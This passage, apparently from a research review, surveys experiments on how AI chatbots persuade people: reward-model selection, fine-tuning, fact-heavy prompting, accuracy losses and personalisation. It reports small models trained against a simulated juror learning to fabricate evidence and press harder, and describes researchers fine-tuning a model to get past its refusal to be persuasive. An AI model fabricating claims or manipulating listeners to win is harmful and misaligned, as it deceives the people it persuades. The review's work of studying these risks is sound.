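The reward model added 2.32 percentage points to a baseline effect of 7.3 points. At the rate persuasiveness rises with scale in open models, the same gain would take about 19 times the pre-training compute. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The reported p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.7 points, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from this kind of fine-tuning. There was no sign that combining the methods gave more or less than the sum of their separate gains.

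One plausible reason imitation did so little is that conversations often succeed because the listener was easy to persuade, and a model learns nothing useful by copying those. The reward model learned from equally noisy outcomes, but it had six times as many conversations. It was also trained to predict the size of the opinion change, so it could learn from failed attempts too.

The researchers couldn't fine-tune most of the commercial models for persuasion, but they could use the reward model to choose among those models' responses. This helped much less with these models.

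| Experiment | Commercial models | Gain from reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Second | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | −0.08 pp (not significant) |
| Third | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 | +0.80 pp |
| Weighted average | | +0.63 pp |

The commercial models started from a higher baseline, 9.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' own post-training makes a model's replies more consistent, which leaves the reward model less variation to choose from (a smaller s in the formula). A less accurate reward model (a smaller r) would have the same effect, but that seems less likely, because this one was itself a version of GPT-4o and had learned from GPT-4o's conversations. The commercial models may also have been closer to the limit of what a short chat can achieve, but that can't fully explain the result, since some combinations of settings in the same experiments scored far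 above 9.8 points.

The researchers regard their result as a lower bound on what a reward model can do. Each conversation used one of eight prompts, such as telling stories or presenting facts, and all the candidate replies at a given turn followed the same prompt. A reward model that could pick a story at one turn and a statistic at the next would have more varied replies to choose from.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

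Ordinary product updates can change persuasiveness by more than the reward model did. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, probably because of different post-training. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so outsiders can't tell whether it intended to make the model more persuasive or whether this was a side effect of another change, such as making answers longer or more informative. The newer version also made more inaccurate claims.

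The update increased persuasiveness by more than the 3.19 points that Hackenburg and colleagues' scaling curve predicts from a hundred times the compute of the leading models. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also emphasises this comparison.

The update added slightly more persuasiveness than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in compute, but the difference is too small to mean much. The interval around the slope puts the hundredfold gain anywhere from 2.1 to 4.3 points. The slope for open models alone, 1.83 points per tenfold increase, predicts a gain of 3.66 points, slightly more than the update delivered. It is safer to conclude that the update was worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute and clearly more than a tenfold one. It was also the largest such difference in the study, so it shows what post-training can do but is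 little guide to the effect of a typical update. Because an update can matter this much, a persuasiveness score for "GPT-4o" means very little without the date of the version tested.

### A small model with a large judge

When the reward model chose the replies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Meta trained the Llama model with about a fiftieth of the compute that outside estimates give for GPT-4o. Based on the trend among open models, that difference in compute corresponds to 3.1 points of persuasiveness, so selecting replies almost exactly offset the small model's disadvantage in scale.

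So an organisation with limited computing power can still have a persuader of that standard. Anyone can download an 8-billion-parameter model and run it on a good laptop, without the safeguards that a company can put around its own service. Writing 12 replies with it takes about a quarter of the computation needed to write one with the 405-billion-parameter model.

However, only part of the system was small. The judge that scored every reply was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could in principle have refused them. The judge also depended on 56,283 conversations with paid participants, or about 8,400 hours at the experiments' average of nine minutes each. A political campaign or a government could easily afford that, though a lone hobbyist probably couldn't. The experiment didn't test whether a small open model could judge replies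 as well.

The small model's gain came from adding a judge, not from fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, but public accounts of this result have blurred the distinction. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* credits supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling together with gains of up to 51%, and quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small models "can be fine-tuned" to match huge proprietary ones.

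The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored nearly 12 points, so the small model had caught up with the previous year's model but was still some way behind the newest. This pattern may well repeat with each generation, in which case cheap systems will keep reaching a given level of persuasiveness some time after the leading developers' systems do.

### The most persuasive combination

Because a persuader will use more than one method, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what one could achieve by combining the best available model, prompt, post-training and use of personal information.

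Using existing data, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how far opinions moved under each combination of settings. They then picked the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect and measured the actual effect of those conversations. To keep lucky results from inflating the answer, they made the prediction for each conversation with a forest trained without that conversation.

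The persuasive effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, it was about 26 points, compared with 15.2.

These 500 conversations can come from several combinations of settings, so 15.9 describes the top end of the experiments rather than a single tested combination. With 500 conversations, its margin of error is about 1.6 points either way if individual ratings scatter by 18 points, as in the worked example in the first section. Higher figures are possible, because the forest could only choose among settings that the researchers had tried in early 2025. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average of 13.9 points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that ordinary products may already be approaching a level of persuasiveness that took a special search to find a year earlier.

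### A study that found the opposite about fine-tuning

In October 2026, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues reported in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* that supervised fine-tuning made models more persuasive. They tested 835 American adults recruited through Prolific. Each person read texts on ten political questions, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny, and rated their agreement before and after each text. They could not reply to the texts. All the AI texts drew on a profile of the reader, including age, politics and a personal value.

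The researchers built their persuader in stages from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Someone had already modified this model to refuse fewer requests, but it still refused an instruction to be more persuasive. They overcame this by fine-tuning it on conspiracy websites. Next they fine-tuned it on arguments from a persuasion dataset published by Anthropic. Finally they applied preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of arguments for the same claim and adjusts its parameters to favour the one in each pair that shifted readers' views more.

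| Text | Readers | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy sites | 164 | 0.103 |
| Same model, then fine-tuned on persuasive arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| Same model, then preference optimisation | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation added 0.03, which was not statistically significant. GPT-4 was no more persuasive than the neutral text.

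Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on 76,977 people and Dalmiere and colleagues' study agree that post-training can make a small model more persuasive. Their results on supervised fine-tuning conflict, although Dalmiere and colleagues present them as consistent. The most likely explanation is that the two studies started with different models. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already hold a sensible conversation and argue a case. Dalmiere and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had just been trained to continue pages from conspiracy websites under an instruction to give its opinion. The fine-tuning gave it examples of short, orderly arguments and an instruction to be persuasive. Much of the gain could therefore have come from learning to do the task at all, just as coherence seemed to explain most of the advantage of larger models in static messages. Repeating the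 fine-tuning on a model that was already competent and compliant would settle this.

The null result for preference optimisation is compatible with the success of the reward model. With about 175 readers in each group, the interval around 0.03 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.2 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain. The preference pairs also came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning examples, so the model may already have learned most of what it could from them.

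GPT-4's result is the most surprising, because the average change among its readers was almost identical to that among readers of the neutral text. Other experiments have repeatedly found that static messages from models of that generation persuade readers. In one by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o's messages had an effect of 6.1 points. The study's follow-up analysis also seems inconsistent with its averages, since it puts GPT-4 ahead of the neutral text by 0.10 to 0.15 at low, middle and high starting attitudes. The estimate for persuasive fine-tuning is more consistent, at about 0.075 for a typical reader in both analyses. The researchers did not preregister the study, and they acknowledge that the data violated assumptions of their planned analysis. The study provides reasonable evidence that fine-tuning can help a model that persuades poorly, but its other findings are weakly supported.

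### Reinforcement learning on simulated listeners

Reinforcement learning changes the persuading model itself, unlike a reward model that only selects its replies. The model has many conversations, and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. This takes far more conversations than researchers can run with people, so two teams used LLMs as the listeners.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Another model played a juror and reported the probability that it would convict. The reward was essentially the rise in that probability over three turns. With a stubborn juror that started at 0.10, the smaller model raised the probability by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after, and the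 larger model by 0.37 before and 0.86 after. The largest possible rise was 0.90, so after training both models persuaded this juror to convict in nearly every case.

The models became more persuasive partly by making up evidence. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and the models also pressed the juror harder to update its belief. Honest tactics such as logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones. When Wei and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each manipulative or deceptive tactic, the models cut their use of these tactics by more than half, but their effect on the juror's belief then grew by only about a quarter during training. Starting from clean examples written by a stronger model improved this trade-off, especially for the larger model. The same LLM played the juror and identified the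 forbidden tactics, so some of the measured improvement could reflect tactics it failed to recognise.

A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which turn helped, so Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, also measured the simulated listener's response after every turn. They asked it three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". They rewarded the persuader for improving those probabilities as well as for the final decision.

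A 4-billion-parameter model trained on both turn-by-turn and end-of-conversation rewards won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the models prompted without further training, reached 25.8%. The same small model reached 35.8% when trained only on the end-of-conversation rewards, and 19.2% when trained only on the turn-by-turn rewards, because it learned to make the listener receptive but not to get a commitment. The fully trained version asked about the listener's concerns first, then moved to concrete plans and asked for a decision. It won more agreement in conversations that would otherwise have ended undecided, but it did not reduce outright refusals.

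Neither team tested its model on people, so how much of this would work on them is unknown. Liu and colleagues found that their model also beat the prompted ones against two listeners it had not trained on, winning over one 75% of the time and the other 45%, which is some evidence that it hadn't just learned the quirks of one opponent. But all three listeners were LLMs, and Chen, Chen and Li found that LLMs agree with one another about what is persuasive far more than they agree with people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It scored simulated listeners on how closely their turn-by-turn changes of belief resembled those of real people. Ordinary prompted LLMs scored 64 and a simulation that explicitly tracked its beliefs scored 81, compared with 80 for a human reference. Training against listeners that track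 their beliefs might produce skills that carry over better to people, and it would reduce the need for a large supply of human conversations to build a persuasive small model.

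## Why volume of information matters, and what it costs in accuracy

Developers and users can also change how a model argues by giving it different instructions, without training it. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the persuading model one of eight prompts. In the basic prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. In the information prompt, they told it to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. In others, they asked it to tell stories, to show that people like the listener already agreed, to argue in the style of a parliamentary debate, or to choose freely among all the techniques. The remaining two prompts came from research on political campaigning. Moral reframing means presenting a position as an expression of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing means drawing out the listener's views before making any argument.

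The information prompt worked best, with an effect of 10.60 pp against 8.34 pp for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 pp. However, the information prompt made GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 less persuasive in later American experiments, as the section on scale described. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt, which gave the model no strategy. The format may have hurt deep canvassing, since a model that spends its first few turns asking questions has little time left to argue in a conversation of about seven turns. The result therefore doesn't show that the technique fails in door-to-door conversations.

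### Counting the claims

To see what the information prompt changed, the researchers measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims the persuader makes in one conversation. The count includes statements like "rents rose by 9% last year" but not opinions like "rents are a disgrace". GPT-4o counted the claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

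Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 percentage points in persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.76, but this estimate is very uncertain (interval 0.05 to 0.99). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. The information prompt also increased persuasion more for that version and GPT-4.5 than for the older GPT-4o.

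Claim density explains only part of the persuasive effect. The reward model described in the previous section increased the open models' effect by 2.32 pp but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, those claims would account for about 0.35 pp of the increase. The replies it picked must also have been better in some other way, perhaps because their claims were more relevant. Across all conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and 75% among the developers' own versions of models.

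Newer models seem to make more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newer model, given a persuasion prompt and issues from the 2025 experiments, made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in those experiments. The newer model is the most obvious reason for the increase, but the comparison probably exaggerates its effect, because the earlier average covers many models and prompts, including small models that argued poorly.

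The researchers randomly assigned prompts rather than claims, and a model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or organise its argument better. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that restricted what the model could say.

### Taking the facts away

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes such experiments, run before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Voters talked to an AI that supported one of two leading candidates, then marked which candidate they preferred on a scale from 0 to 100. These figures are the gap between people who talked to one candidate's AI and people who talked to the other's, so they are roughly twice the effect of a single conversation. If each AI moves its listeners five points towards its candidate, the gap is ten points.

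| Country | Gap with ordinary prompt | Reduction when the AI could not use facts |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10.0 points | 5.9 points |
| Poland | 9.9 points | 7.7 points |

Without facts, the AI lost 59% of its effect in Canada and 78% in Poland. In Poland, the AI supporting Karol Nawrocki moved people 5.2 points towards him with the ordinary prompt but 0.4 points without facts, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without facts, it moved people who already supported him 3.3 points towards his opponent.

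The prompt behind these results barred the model from using facts, critical thinking, counterevidence or any strategy based on reasons, and required it to keep its remarks general. This left it mostly with analogy, metaphor and goodwill. The experiments show that an AI persuades poorly without arguments, but they can't separate the contribution of facts from that of reasoning.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found much the same in a different setting. Their 2,193 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed, and an AI then argued against it. In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale after an ordinary conversation and by 3.8 points when the AI had to do without evidence and reasoning. Some of the smaller drop may be drift, since belief fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment among people who had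 discussed an unrelated topic. It made no detectable difference whether participants were told in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, the conversation was presented as a debate, or the AI was told to inform people instead of persuading them.

Costello and colleagues also tested volume by telling the AI to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. Belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than with the longer replies. They suggest that persuasion may depend on finding the right evidence for a particular believer, not on the amount of evidence. This is plausible, since participants had told the AI why they believed the theory, and in the second experiment a single tailored message kept about 79% of the full conversation's effect. But the comparison between short and long replies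 could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, and cutting the claims by a third might well reduce the effect by less than that.

### AI against human persuaders

If information persuades, AI should have an advantage over even very good human persuaders, because no person can recall and type facts as fast as a model. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2026 by connecting participants live with either an AI or a human persuader. The chats covered ten British policy stances in much the same format as in 2025, and half lasted more than 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person and gave every AI the information prompt.

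Study 1 used three groups of people. The first was 132 ordinary Prolific workers, who earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for those in the top tenth. The second was drawn from a three-week knockout tournament to find talented persuaders, in which 1,154 workers held 9,475 conversations. About the top tenth qualified, and 87 of them took part for £24 an hour. The four best persuaders in this group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Everyone in the group also received a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their persuasive effect relative to the AI's, so somebody half as persuasive as the AI would earn £7.50. The average bonus was about £8.

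The third group was 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, with nearly nine years of competitive experience on average. They had the same prizes and bonus scheme as the tournament group, got three weeks' notice, and were paid £30 an hour for about eight hours of research. They also chose the stances that everyone in the experiments argued for.

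Debaters try to persuade judges, so Study 3 used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who persuade the public for a living. Half had held more than about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week in advance and competed for the same top prizes.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead | 95% interval for the lead |
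|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament-selected workers | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp | 4.3 to 7.5 |

Skill and incentives helped, since the debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as the ordinary workers, but the AI was still more persuasive than every group. Its lead over the debaters was larger, at 6.0 percentage points, when the researchers compared them only with the AI conversations in Study 1.

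An average can hide a few exceptional individuals, so the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two studies. The largest estimate was 9.9 pp, four points below the AI's effect. The method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, so it could underestimate an unusually persuasive person. Without this adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance would produce about 16 if every persuader matched the AI. The AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Of the people who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

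The chat rules favoured the AI in one respect. To stop people from using AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A real campaigner could paste in a prepared paragraph of statistics. The persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, so the contest doesn't show whether an AI would beat a friend or a trusted doctor.

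### Slowing the AI down

Part of Study 2 tested whether coaching could close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote messages 19% longer and made 54% more claims. But this was only about 1.6 extra claims per conversation, which would add about half a percentage point at the 2025 rate of 0.30 pp per claim. Coaching had no detectable effect on their persuasiveness, which is unsurprising given such a small expected gain. The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 pp.

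The researchers then slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to roughly match the debaters. In Study 1, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers now delayed each AI message by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words.

Models are bad at hitting a word limit, so the researchers reset the requested length every day:

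requested length = (target average − p × average so far) ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of planned conversations already collected. If 40% are done and the messages so far have averaged 60 words, the remaining messages must average (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words, so the researchers ask the model for 45. In the end, the model's messages averaged 55 words, close to the length of the debaters' messages.

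The handicapped AI was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the unrestricted one (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5) and tied with the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 pp, interval −1.7 to +1.6). Conversations with both versions of the AI lasted about six and a half turns, but the restriction reduced the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

This is the best evidence that the AI's lead over people depends on how much it can say. It also shows that volume accounts for only part of the AI's total effect, since the AI kept about 70% of its persuasiveness with messages a fifth as long and a third as many claims. At 0.30 pp per claim, losing 25 claims should have reduced the effect by 7.5 pp, but the actual drop was 4.2 pp, probably because each additional claim adds less than the one before. If the effect rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, a drop of 4.2 pp between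 37 and 12 claims means that each doubling adds about 2.6 pp. By that rule, the shorter replies in Costello and colleagues' experiment would have reduced the effect by only about 1.5 pp, far too little for them to detect reliably.

Listeners' ratings of their partner also suggest that information matters for persuasion. The restriction cut about 12 points each from ratings of how strong the partner's arguments were and how much listeners had learned. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by about half as much.

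Across 13 human and AI conditions in Studies 1 and 2, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). These effects are averages over hundreds of conversations, so the result doesn't mean that counting claims predicts how one person will respond. The fit was equally good among humans, but that is weaker evidence because the two studies had only four groups of human persuaders.

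The number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the handicapped AI, although they made only four to five claims per conversation, judging by their reported improvement, and the AI made 12. Each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive. A regression that adjusts for the number of claims weakly supports this. With the handicapped AI included, people were 1.4 pp more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims (interval −0.1 to 3.0). The AI may therefore have won despite using each claim less effectively.

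### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why claims persuade, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little weight, as it would for someone who updates carefully on evidence. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. If each claim had a 5% chance of being that argument, the chance that at least one of n claims succeeds would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. Each additional claim would therefore add less than the one before. This explanation also fits Costello and colleagues' suggestion about the right evidence, because a model given the listener's reasons needs fewer attempts to find the argument that matters.

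The third possibility is that people treat the number of arguments as a sign that a case is strong, without examining the arguments themselves. Somebody who hears thirty reasons to build a runway may conclude that the idea has merit. If so, a model could become more persuasive by adding weak or irrelevant claims. An experiment could test this by holding the number of claims fixed and varying their quality, but none of these experiments did.

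Other explanations concern how the listener sees the speaker. Stanford University (2025) describes an experiment by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to messages they disagreed with when told the messages came from AI, because they considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes an experiment in which he and a colleague told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to a person. But the same kind of AI wrote all the replies, and it argued against the participant's opinion on matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something whose opinion they can't change.

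This could affect the test of the handicapped AI. Participants didn't know who their partner was, but 294 words arriving in under a second strongly suggests an AI. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages raised ratings of how human it seemed by 7.5 points, so people may have argued back more because they thought they were talking to a person. The long, fast messages may also have given them less opportunity to think of objections. Either process could explain some of the 4.2 pp, independently of the facts themselves.

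But I doubt that beliefs about the speaker explain most of it. In the 2025 experiments, every persuader was an AI and the prompts still made a large difference. Lin and colleagues' no-facts results also come from comparing one AI with another. Costello and colleagues found that an AI without evidence persuaded poorly, and that the ordinary version still reduced belief by an estimated 10.7 points among people with low trust in AI. Tomaino's topics were matters of taste, on which people may have little reason to defend their position. In an earlier experiment described in FBK Magazine, people who thought their opponent was an AI agreed with it more, but they might have decided it was an AI because it had persuaded them.

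### What volume costs in accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On the validation sample, the ratings correlated 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers, but all the messages in that sample came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the method is less well tested on other models. A cut-off of 50 is also generous, and checking claims one at a time doesn't detect a misleading selection of true claims.

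By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate. The information prompt lowered that share in the most persuasive models.

| Model | Accurate claims, other prompts | Accurate claims, information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The two GPT-4.5 rows differ by 12 to 16 points under the same kind of prompt, so the drop from left to right is more reliable than any single percentage.

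The figures for GPT-4o suggest how the drop happens. Under the other prompts, it made roughly 10 claims per conversation and 78% were accurate, which is about 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones. Under the information prompt, it made roughly 25 claims and 62% were accurate, which is about 15 or 16 accurate claims and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones. So only about half of the roughly 15 extra claims were accurate. A plausible reason is that the model states its best-supported facts first and then runs short, but is still under instruction to supply more.

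In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be the most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. These conversations also contained more claims, 22.1 compared with an average of 5.6, so each listener heard roughly seven inaccurate claims, compared with one in an average conversation, and about three times as many accurate ones. These listeners could end up better or worse informed, depending on which claims they remember.

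Other changes that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points in the open models, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the August 2024 version. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) concludes that persuasion and accuracy trade off against each other. This fairly describes the commercial models, but among open models with the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Fine-tuning on successful conversations also raised accuracy by 4.9 points with no loss of persuasiveness.

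Accuracy also depends on what the model has to argue for. In Lin and colleagues' experiment before the 2024 American election, the AI arguing for Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy than the one arguing for Kamala Harris, although both were instructed to be fact-based. Twelve other models were also less accurate when arguing for Trump. The fact-checker was an AI, so the researchers asked a balanced group of 801 Democrats and Republicans to review 80 of its verdicts, and on average the group agreed with every one. The AI supporting the right-leaning candidate was also less accurate in Canada and Poland, but the gap was much smaller. The AIs arguing for and against a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs were about equally accurate.

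### Is falsehood a cause of persuasion or a by-product?

Persuasive models might make more false claims because falsehoods persuade better, since an invented statistic can be as striking as the speaker likes. Or they might make more false claims simply because they make so many claims. If falsehoods persuade better, making a model more honest will make it less persuasive. If they are only a by-product of making many claims, a developer could improve accuracy without losing persuasiveness, and a malicious user would gain little by asking for lies.

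Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling the 405-billion-parameter Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and persuasiveness fell by 0.73 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They therefore found no evidence that lying helps. But the test was weak, because even if falsehoods were very persuasive, such a small increase in their share of claims would barely affect measured persuasiveness.

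Their comparison across all conditions is more informative. If falsehoods had extra persuasive power, conditions with more inaccurate claims should have produced larger effects than other conditions with the same total number of claims. The researchers found no significant sign of this in any of the three experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues report a similar result for the 2026 experiments, in which accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The number of accurate claims alone predicted a condition's effect less well than the total number did (R² of 0.75 versus 0.89), so inaccurate claims seem to contribute to persuasion too.

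The Polish election provides a rough, separate check. With the ordinary prompt, the AI arguing for Nawrocki was 6.3 points less accurate than the one arguing for his opponent, yet both moved people by about 5.2 points. The candidates and their voters differed in many other ways, so this isn't conclusive, but it fits the idea that inaccuracy doesn't make an AI more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the 2025 experiments and the election study, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (2025), "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

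The evidence suggests that inaccuracy is a by-product, at least for models prompted to inform people. The evidence is less reassuring for models that developers train to win. As the previous section described, the small models that Wei and colleagues trained on a simulated juror learned to fabricate evidence because nothing in their reward discouraged it.

Listeners apparently accept false claims as readily as true ones, so falsehood does harm even when it is only a by-product. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Listeners therefore put little pressure on a persuader to be accurate. Developers can do more, and the models in those experiments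 differed widely, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate.

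## Knowing the listener: personal data and theory of mind

Personalisation means giving a model information about the listener so that it can tailor its arguments. The main reason to expect this to increase persuasion is that the model could choose the claim that matters to the listener instead of making dozens. Tailoring may also help by holding people's attention. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people take more interest in a message, and think harder about it, when its context is meaningful to them.

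Early results with LLMs supported the idea. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported four studies with 1,788 people. Messages that ChatGPT wrote to fit the reader's psychological profile had more influence than messages it wrote without one. Some of the outcomes were readers' own judgements of how persuasive a message was, which is a weaker test than measuring whether their views changed.

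Tailoring can only help if people respond differently to the same argument. Suppose half the residents of a town are commuters and half are parents, and a campaign wants them to support a tram. An argument about journey times moves commuters by 10 points and parents by 6, while an argument about road safety does the reverse. Sending everyone the same argument moves opinion by 8 points on average. Sending each group its better argument moves it by 10. If the campaign's data picks the better argument with probability p, the gain over a single message is

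gain = 10p + 6(1 − p) − 8 = 4p − 2

Perfect data therefore adds 2 points, data that is right three times in four adds 1, and data that is right half the time adds nothing. If both arguments moved both groups by 8 points, even perfect data would add nothing. Researchers disagree about how much people differ in which arguments persuade them, so they also disagree about how much personalisation could achieve.

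### Data supplied and data inferred

A model can get information about a listener beforehand, from a survey, a customer account or a voter file, or infer it during the conversation. A listener who complains about parking at the hospital after a night shift reveals something about their job, their hours and how they travel. Voice and video would give a model more to infer from. Memory features combine the two methods by supplying facts the model picked up in one conversation to the next.

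Most experiments compare a model that has a profile of the listener with one that doesn't, but both models can read everything the listener types. The difference in persuasiveness therefore measures what the profile adds beyond what the model learns from the conversation. A small difference could mean that knowing the listener helps little, or that the conversation had already revealed most of what was useful.

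### The conflicting evidence

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personal data helps persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned 900 Americans a side on topics such as school uniforms and had them debate either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes. In half of the conditions, the opponent saw the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

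The researchers measured agreement with the opponent's side on a five-point scale and reported the results as odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance is odds of 1. Debating GPT-4 when it had personal data raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.2% (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%) compared with debating a human who had none. This would raise a 50% chance of higher agreement to about 64%.

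That figure combines the effects of using GPT-4 and of having the data. Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the data itself raised the odds by about 49%. The paper originally reported this difference as significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2026) withdrew that result because of a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07, and the interval for the 49% estimate runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. Articles that cite this experiment as proof that personalisation makes GPT-4 more persuasive are therefore out of date. The finding that personalised GPT-4 beat human debaters still stands.

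In their 2025 conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using personal data:

- In the first experiment, they added the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it to the model's prompt.
- In the second, they fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which came with personal data. This included the rating and explanation, along with nine other items such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
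- In the second and third, they gave the same data to the reward model that chose among candidate replies.

Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average gain is less than a fifth of what the information prompt added, and about what the scaling line predicts from slightly less than twice the compute.

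In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) discuss their earlier experiment, in which tailoring political messages to readers' demographics did not make the messages more persuasive. They tested one model with one way of prompting it, so they do not rule out personalisation, and they expect that later models or other designs might do better.

### What could reconcile the results

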